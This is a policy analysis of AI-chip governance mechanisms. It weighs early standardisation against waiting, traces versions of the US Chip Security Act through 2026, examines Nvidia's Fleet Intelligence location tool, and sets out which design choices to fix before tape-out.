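Waiting alone does not reveal security flaws. Blaze needed a prototype to find the fault in Clipper, and researchers found SGX's flaws after Intel had started selling it.

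However, use reveals less about the most capable adversaries. A smuggler's customer may boast about defeating a licence check, and cheap tools for doing so may appear online, but a state that defeated a meter would try to keep its success secret, and the meter would keep sending plausible reports. For a treaty, p could be low even after years of use, so attack tests before tape-out matter more than they would for an export rule aimed at resellers.

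### How an early standard ends the comparison

The two-design model makes learning easier than it really is. It assumes that exactly one design is right, so a government that discovers A has failed also knows that B will work. *Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) instead assumes that people learn what a technology is worth only by using it.

In Choi's model, two users choose between two technologies, and each user benefits if the other makes the same choice. They can agree on a standard at the start, which gives them immediate compatibility but leaves the rival technology untested. Or they can each try a different technology for one period, without compatibility, and then choose with knowledge of both. Choi assumes that if an early standard proves disappointing, the rival's expected value will be too low to justify the cost of switching.

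The same thing can happen with the numbers used above. Suppose each design has an independent 50% chance of working, and the government builds A and finds that it does not work. B's expected value in the second period is then 5. If switching costs 6, the government will keep A, which it knows is useless, even though B might have been worth 10. If the government had tried both designs first, it would have known whether switching was worthwhile.

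*Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan, 1991) examines whether a central authority would do better than a market. In the model, the authority chooses the technology for each successive adopter. Its intervention can raise the expected value of the whole process, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it is not necessarily the best. Choi's assumption suggests how even a sensible authority could settle on an inferior technology. If a pilot of design B goes badly because of an unrelated network fault, the authority may reasonably send the next orders to A. Those orders provide more evidence about A and none about B, so the misleading pilot result goes uncorrected.

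Early standards can also weaken the incentive to improve a design. *Evolving Technologies and Standardization* (Cabral and Salant, 2007) argues that firms sharing a standard can free-ride on one another's research, so each has less reason to pay for its own. Companies already have little incentive to improve governance mechanisms, and a standard that gave every chip maker the benefit of one company's improvements could weaken that incentive further.

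Trying several designs creates its own problem. Choi finds that once users have invested in different technologies, too few switch to the better one, because each ignores how switching would benefit the others. Users who foresee this agree on a standard too early. A government could reduce the problem by announcing before the trial when it will choose a design and who will pay to convert the sites that used another. It would have to keep that promise even after operators had trained staff and written software for the design it rejected.

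### The case against waiting

The main drawback of waiting is that a government goes without the protection these designs could offer. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Regular location checks could have revealed the move soon after the chips left.

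Waiting also affects honest customers. CNAS argues that because officials cannot see where chips go or how people use them, they have to apply export controls to whole categories of buyers. It expects these controls to spread as better chips and algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous model. Broad controls also encourage foreign companies to stop using American suppliers, which would weaken US influence over later rules.

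Some of these losses are as hard to reverse as a bad circuit. Chips sold without a mechanism remain in use, and nobody can undo a training run already completed on smuggled hardware. Suppose any first-period chips without the right design reduce the second-period benefit by 2, whatever the government does later. A government that waits always suffers this loss, while one that builds first suffers it only if it chose the wrong design. If building first and waiting are both certain to reveal the right design, the highest replacement cost at which the government should build first rises from 4 to 6.

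The strongest reason not to wait is that others can still settle on a design while a government delays. NIST points out in a paper on the economic effects of standardisation that it often happens without a formal standard. Standardisation can also keep a technology in use for too long by discouraging investment in its successor. Chip makers will continue to sell keys, attestation and monitoring products such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, and data centres will build their procedures around them. By the time an agency is ready to write a rule, one supplier's reports may be the only evidence that most chip owners can easily provide.

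In the model, waiting loses its whole advantage if one design becomes established in the meantime without giving the regulator any protection in the first period. If the government then learns that the other design is right, it incurs the replacement cost s, just as it would have if it had built the wrong design itself. With p and q both equal to 1, waiting is worth 10 - s/2 and building first is worth 12 - s/2, so building first is better by 2 whatever the value of s.

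A real supplier's design might provide some protection, which would narrow the gap. The government could also state early which assurances it will require, and against which adversaries, without endorsing a product. Suppliers would then know that an established design might not qualify. But the announcement would have to be credible, and officials would find it harder to reject a product once most data centres had installed it.

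### Research in the meantime

People who favour delay can reply that governments can prepare while they wait. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that researchers create tools and let governments decide later whether to use them. They argue that research cannot simply react to events, because changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach commercial production. If a new circuit takes three years to develop, a government that starts only when it sees a threat will go without that circuit for three years.

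Research raises q without adding to the installed base. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) observes that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance, and that public funds can influence how many approaches researchers pursue in parallel. The two-design model is such a case. If one research programme has a 60% chance of revealing the right design, waiting is worth 8. A second, independent programme with the same chance raises the total chance to 84% and the value of waiting to 9.2, so it is worth funding if it costs less than 1.2.

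Some of that spending would be useful even if no government adopted a mechanism. CNAS notes that AI developers want better physical security and confidential computing to keep thieves from copying their models, and that the same research would help secure a governance mechanism. It suggests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, could fund the riskier early work.

How much we can learn from a prototype depends on the question. Fisher and Hanemann note that even when learning requires building, a small amount of building may provide most of the information. A few dozen test chips could be enough to find a serious fault in the boot code. Measuring the rate of false alarms takes a much larger trial. If 1,000 chips ran for a month without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% a month, by a standard statistical rule, or about 3,000 false alarms a month across a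 million chips. If 100,000 chips ran for a month without one, that upper limit would fall to about 30.

For location checks, a trial of that size could use firmware on chips already in data centres, so it would be easy to reverse. A trial of a new limit on links between chips would need thousands of chips with the new circuits, which would come close to selling a first version. Research therefore preserves most of the option to change the design later when the open question is about a security flaw or a rule, but less when only large-scale use of new hardware can answer it.

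Engineers could also finish a design, pay outsiders to attack a prototype, and stop just before tape-out for mass production. If the government decided to go ahead, it would then have to wait only for manufacturing and delivery. But the design would become outdated as chips changed, so somebody would have to keep paying engineers to adapt it to each new generation. The design also wouldn't make smuggling any harder until it was put into use.

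### Complications that the model leaves out

There are more than two possible designs. Suppose there are four and only one is right. A government that builds one at random has a 25% chance of choosing correctly, and if that design fails, three candidates remain. With the same benefits as before, building first is worth at most 6, even if replacement is free. Waiting is better if research has more than about a 47% chance of identifying the right design. A larger choice of designs therefore favours research over early fabrication, provided that researchers can tell the designs apart.

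A wrong design can also be worse than having no design. If a government relaxed its export controls because it trusted a meter that did not work, it could lose protection it already had. Suppose a wrong design does 4 units of harm in the first period. If building and waiting both reveal the answer for certain, building first is worth 10 - s/2, which at best equals the value of waiting. CNAS's staged plan avoids much of this danger by starting with exports that the government already intended to allow.

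The model also assumes that the government will replace a design once it knows the design is wrong, but a mandate may be hard to repeal once companies have paid to comply with it. If legislators would agree to a replacement only half the time, that would affect the decision in the same way as halving p. The government should then wait if waiting is fully informative, even if replacement itself costs nothing.

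Political difficulty can also count against waiting, because a legislature that would pass a mandate this year may not pass one later. Waiting that fully settles the question is worth 10 only if the government can still act by then. If the chance of that is below 70%, building at once is better, even if nobody could ever replace the design.

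## What do current bills and products fix, and what do they leave open?

In December 2026, the US Congress was close to deciding whether to require location checks for advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make their exporters use some mechanism that can show whether the chips have gone to a prohibited country. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, and the versions leave different choices open.

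### How the Chip Security Act has changed

Representative Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The department would then spend up to a year studying stronger "secondary" mechanisms, including ways to verify workloads and to change how smuggled chips function. If it judged any of them appropriate, it would have to require them within two years of finishing the study. Senator Tom Cotton's companion bill kept these deadlines and added the Defense Department to the study, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

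Supporters present this openness as a strength. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the bill does not prescribe a method and that even on-site inspections might qualify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July, made this flexibility explicit by listing audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, and ping-based checks through landmark servers, and by letting the department accept other methods. It also moved the deadline to one year and stated that the Act did not direct the department to require kill switches or hardware-based location checks.

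On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes this version as requiring security mechanisms that could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. BIS would also report to Congress on how well the mechanisms worked.

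The budget office put the agency's cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, all of it to pay ten additional employees. The estimate includes no money for laboratory attacks on the mechanisms. The office also expected the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only requests for information. Federal law does not count conditions on an export licence as a mandate, so the figure is little guide to what the mechanisms would cost.

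In June 2026, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Its main duty now requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, and no longer mentions location verification.

| Question | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of July 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
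| What must the mechanism do? | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| How soon after enactment? | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
| Which methods count? | Any type; none named | Audits, certifications, ping-based checks and others | Much the same list, and requirements may vary by region and company |
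| How can the department add stronger mechanisms? | Study within one year; compulsory within two more if judged appropriate | Study within two years; compulsory within two more if judged appropriate | Study within two years and then yearly for three; the department may make them compulsory within two years of a study |
| How can requirements end? | No expiry date | No expiry date; a waiver if wider controls on foreign-made chips fall short | No expiry date; a waiver on competitiveness and security grounds, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

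The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the Senate included the Chip Security Act in its version of the defence bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from December, describes a requirement that chipmakers track their advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising MIT Technology Review, adds that companies could use inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. Neither newspaper article gives the Senate version's deadlines or review clauses, which matter most for entrenchment.

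As of 3 December 2026, the Act was not law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety advocacy group, guessed that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

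### What the wording could entrench

None of the three texts in the table fixes a circuit, a key or a message format. The June version doesn't direct the department to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. If it passed, the flaws in a poor first version would mostly be in procedures or software, which people could correct without a new tape-out. However, a few phrases could make even software hard to change.

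All three texts require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Congress probably meant to protect companies from demands for technology that does not exist yet. Read strictly, though, the phrase ties the basic requirement to what engineers can do on the day the bill becomes law. To require anything newer, the department would then have to use the slower process for enhancements.

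Huizenga's amendment also leaves a gap in how enhancements reach installed chips. It would let the department require an enhanced mechanism when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre could probably download better software, but this clause would not require its owner to install it unless the chip moved again. BIS might impose that duty under its other powers.

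If the amendment became law on 31 December 2026 and the department used all the time allowed, the basic rule would arrive at the end of 2027 and the first study of enhancements at the end of 2028. An enhancement from that study might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, compared with the end of 2029 under the May 2025 bill. The last required study would be due at the end of 2031, and some chips exported that year could still be running in 2040.

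The amendment also puts part of the work in the wrong order. Heim recommends defining the threat model before choosing a mechanism, but the amendment mentions updating threat models only as research that might support later enhancements. The early report must recommend mechanisms that detect diversion and smuggling, so the implied adversary is a smuggler. That is a reasonable starting point for an export rule, but it would become a problem if officials later relied on the same checks against a state that had the chips in its own laboratory.

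The main duty also mostly leaves out remote renters. The compulsory mechanism only has to detect diversion, although the department would have to study mechanisms that reveal whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses rented computing. The department could still record each exported chip's location and current end user, which would be useful under either kind of rule.

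The definition of a covered chip is less likely to become outdated. It starts from export category 3A090 and related categories but extends to functionally equivalent items, and the department must routinely revise it so that it covers only data-centre products. Congress would not have to amend the Act every time Nvidia changed a product line.

### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae. The trade bodies that asked Congress for a feasibility review in July 2025 also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first.

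The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the checks won't work. The criticism is fair if the associations would accept only a worldwide rollout as evidence. But they have a point about scale, since the prototypes provide little evidence about false alarms. A trial on 100,000 chips would give both sides much more evidence without requiring a worldwide mandate.

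The feasibility objection is also weaker against the bill than against ping-based checks. Some data centres keep their chips off the internet, and the associations argued that these data centres could not comply. The fund replies that they could use inspections or certifications instead. An exporter who doubted that ping-based checks would work could also use inspections or certifications, at least at first.

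Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could check chips' locations. But they "never put anything in writing", he said. Nvidia did not respond to the publication's questions. Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. His account is consistent with Nvidia's earlier public remark that software location checks are feasible to develop, and the company has since released a product that reports where its chips are. The account does not show how well the checks would work against owners who try to cheat.

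Cost may now matter more than feasibility. According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that ping-based verification was the cheapest of the bill's options. MIT Technology Review also considers it the hardest to evade. If both assessments are right, most companies would probably choose it even if Congress didn't require it, so the law could make one method dominant without mandating it.

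Combining verification methods would give better coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that someone could fake a remote video inspection with AI-generated footage. It suggests using delay checks to find anomalies and then sending an inspector or requesting a video tour. A department that accepted only delay checks because they were cheap would have no other evidence to compare them with.

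The two sides also disagree about how much smuggling there is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered was "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing capacity China already has. These claims do not directly contradict each other, because Nvidia was referring to known cases and the estimate includes undetected ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a study by C4ADS, a research non-profit. The study traced only $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs along regional trade routes but linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Routine location checks would help to establish the true figure, which is one of the few facts that waiting alone is unlikely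 to reveal.

### The security objections

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in 2025 that a location mechanism might give attackers a way into chips used by American hospitals, companies and government agencies. It also said that if Congress updated the rules later, older chips could keep their vulnerabilities, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with outdated products.

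The centre was writing about the 2025 bills, which required the department to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function. The June 2026 amendment drops that requirement and exempts chips inside the United States. The warning about older chips still applies to any mechanism that relies on their boot code or device keys. It applies less strongly to a program that an owner can update or remove, although the gap in the amendment would let some owners abroad keep the faulty version.

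Both sides overstate what the amendment does about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause it quotes, which the amendment largely keeps, only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require them, and it leaves in place any power the department may already have under other export laws. Critics also go too far if they describe the current proposal as a mandate for remote shutdown, because it contains none.

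In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted that an earlier draft did not explain how to verify a chip's location if someone had broken its trusted execution environment, or what would happen to owners who faked their signals. The June amendment partly addresses faked signals. The final rule under the amendment may require companies to report failed checks and signs of tampering after a reasonable time for repair, and violations carry the penalties of existing export law. The amendment leaves the problem of broken environments to later studies, which must estimate how much it would cost to defeat each method at scale. That estimate would be valuable before the first rule, but it may not be due until a year after that rule.

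### How Fleet Intelligence works

While Congress debated, Nvidia built location software that became Fleet Intelligence. TRT World reported in December 2025 that the company had privately demonstrated the software, which is optional and estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia-run servers. Nvidia expected to support its Blackwell chips first and was exploring support for older ones.

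The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia but cannot change the GPUs' settings. Data-centre managers can use the service to locate each GPU and to find overheating chips, wasted power and outdated software. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia cannot use the service to switch a chip off.

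Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Without attestation, a regulator must rely more on data from a server the owner controls, which a dishonest owner might be able to alter. Reports on Hopper chips, which smugglers are known to have moved, are therefore probably the easiest to fake.

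When the product launched, Jacobs thought it was unlikely to work as a serious control on smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since given them reasons to use it. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the companies will use it to verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits, and Nvidia will also check customer sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

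Nvidia's announcement left out much of what an enforceable rule would contain. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chip generations the requirement covers or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedures or penalties.

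Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 covered GPUs is roughly the size of trial that could measure the rate of false alarms, but the figure alone does not give that rate. As TecnoAndroid points out, it also does not show how well the system detects diversion. Congress would have much better evidence about feasibility if Nvidia published how often checks fail, why they fail and how long customers take to resolve them, although the data would still come mainly from customers with no reason to cheat.

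### Is one supplier's tool becoming the standard?

Fleet Intelligence is not yet widely used, measured by the number of chips. Even if each of its GPUs were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 of them would amount to only 2% of the world's computing capacity in January 2026. The tool also does not verify chips from AMD or Google.

The largest chip owners may never need Fleet Intelligence. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and under the June amendment, an American company could certify its own chips if it kept secure and continuous control of them. Fleet Intelligence would then matter most for foreign cloud companies, a small part of the market where much of the suspected diversion takes place.

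Within that group, the tool could become the standard quickly. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's chips has to install it, and can then use its reports in a BIS audit. Once inspectors have learned to read those reports, a company with a different system would have to persuade them that its evidence is as good. A design can become entrenched by default in this way while a government waits to act. The Standard notes that Nvidia's announcement could ease some lawmakers' concerns, so the product might also reduce the pressure for a law.

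The software would be easy to replace, but it would be harder to change Nvidia's position as both the seller of the chips and the source of evidence about them. A company that discovers that a large customer has diverted chips may lose that customer and have to explain its own sales to investigators. Officials could check Nvidia's conclusions if companies had to share the raw delay measurements with BIS and some landmark servers were under independent control.

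BIS could keep the market open by defining the evidence it will accept. A report might have to contain the chip's identity, a signed reply to a fresh challenge, the measured delay and the software versions. Nvidia could meet this requirement with Fleet Intelligence, AMD with its own tool, and an independent auditor with a third. BIS would have to publish the requirement before one company's format became the only one its inspectors knew.

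### Foster's licensing bill

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not stop anyone from using it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, that bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

The bill will be an early test of the claim that a modest first version leads to a stronger one. Location checks would give a later licensing agency some of the information it would need about which chips exist, who has them and whether their firmware is genuine. Petrie's firmware licences could use the same chip identities as the location checks.

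Requiring location checks first might make it politically harder to require licences later. The May 2025 bill did not include the clause disclaiming kill switches, but the July draft and the June 2026 amendment did. Supporters have used the clause to reassure chip buyers, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund states that it doesn't want kill switches either. Some of the Act's supporters may oppose Foster's bill because a chip that will not connect without a licence is similar to a kill switch. Nvidia could also argue that location checks should have a few years to work first.

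A 2027 vote on a licensing bill would still be weak evidence about location checks on its own, because the bill could pass on political momentum or fail because that momentum had faded. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* attributes the new momentum for chip bills partly to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and partly to the Democrats' victory in the November elections. The bill's details would be more informative. If Foster's bill reused the identities and records that location checks had created, and engineers could add licensing to chips already sold, the staged approach would have worked as its supporters expect. If the bill needed new circuits because the first mechanism had been built around certificates and inspections, the earlier law would have produced information about smuggling but little progress towards licensing.

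### Drafting tools that keep a design open

An outcome-based requirement states what a mechanism must prove and leaves the method to the company. The June amendment does this for diversion, but its term "reliable" is vague, and a lenient official could accept a very weak mechanism. The rule could instead set a measurable target, such as detecting a chip's move to a prohibited country within seven days in at least 95% of tests by an independent team with a stated budget. The budget would specify how well funded an attacker the mechanism must withstand, and the department could raise that budget as attacks became cheaper.

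Version numbers let a regulator distinguish old evidence from new. Suppose version 1 of a location report contains a signed reply and version 2 also proves which firmware the chip was running. The department could accept version 1 for ordinary customers and require version 2 for countries with a high risk of diversion. It would also need a date after which newly sold chips could no longer use version 1. Britain had such a cut-off for its first smart meters and postponed it four times. A rule should therefore make postponement difficult, perhaps by requiring officials to publish how many outdated units each delay would add.

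Scheduled reviews help only if they continue for as long as the mechanism does. The June amendment requires four, all within five years of enactment. Reviews could instead continue while covered chips remain in use, with an extra one whenever a new chip generation arrives or a researcher publishes a successful attack. They would need a budget for testing, because ten employees who also have to write rules and process licence applications would struggle to evaluate attacks on several companies' chips every year.

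Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether a rule is still worth having. For example, the AI Overwatch Act, part of the Senate's defence bill, would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The ban was to last 18 months, shortened from two years, according to a July report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

An 18-month limit would be far too short for a requirement to change circuits. Major architectural changes take two to three years, so chip makers could wait for the requirement to lapse. Short expiry dates work better for thresholds and lists of accepted methods, which officials can renew or rewrite without waiting for new chips to be made. The underlying duty to prove where a chip is could last much longer, so that deadlock in Congress would not end the whole scheme.

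### What to fix early and what to leave open

A government can fix a choice early without specifying every detail. For example, it can require every chip to have a protected identity without choosing the key format. The design must include the feature before tape-out.

Replaceable cryptography takes the most resources of any item on the early list. A chip can switch to a new method only if its designers left enough memory, and sometimes the right circuits, to run it. Chips built to Caliptra's first version, for example, cannot switch to the newest signatures for their own firmware. Extra methods also give attackers more to examine. Replaceability still seems worthwhile for the signatures that protect updates, because if those signatures failed, nearly every other repair would be impossible.

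Enforcement actions are the hardest part of a design to leave open. A regulator may have good reasons to move from warnings to slowing chips or shutting them down, but buyers will pay less for a chip that a future official could disable. Designers can limit this problem by deciding early what an update may never do and leaving the choice among milder measures for later. A government that thinks it may eventually need shutdowns should say so before the first sale, even if that makes the chips harder to sell.

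| Design choice | When to settle it | Reason | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected identity for each chip | Before the first tape-out | Every proposed function needs it, and a chip without a protected key cannot gain one by download | Require the capability, not a key format |
| Signed updates that owners cannot roll back | Before the first tape-out | They deliver later corrections, and the boot code that checks them is permanent | Minimum firmware versions, with dates for retiring old ones |
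| Replaceable cryptography and a way to change the licence issuer | Before the first tape-out | A method may fail, or an institution may change, while the chips are still running | Tests that switch a working chip to a new method and a new issuer |
| Limits on what an update may do | Before the first sale | Buyers need an assurance that later officials cannot easily withdraw | A permanent list of prohibited actions |
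| Strength of physical protection | At each tape-out | Attack tools improve, and nobody can add most protections by download | A stated adversary and attack budget for each chip generation |
| Thresholds | Leave open | Arithmetic, training methods and export rules have all changed since 2024 | Agency rules with short expiry dates |
| Workload categories | Leave open | Training and inference are becoming harder to separate, and regulators may need new distinctions | Numbered definitions and scheduled reviews |
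| Accepted evidence and who collects it | Leave open | One supplier's tool could otherwise become the only way to comply | An outcome-based requirement with a public test |
| Enforcement actions within the fixed limits | Leave open | The right response depends on the error rate and the adversary, which only use and testing can reveal | Separate approval for each stronger action |
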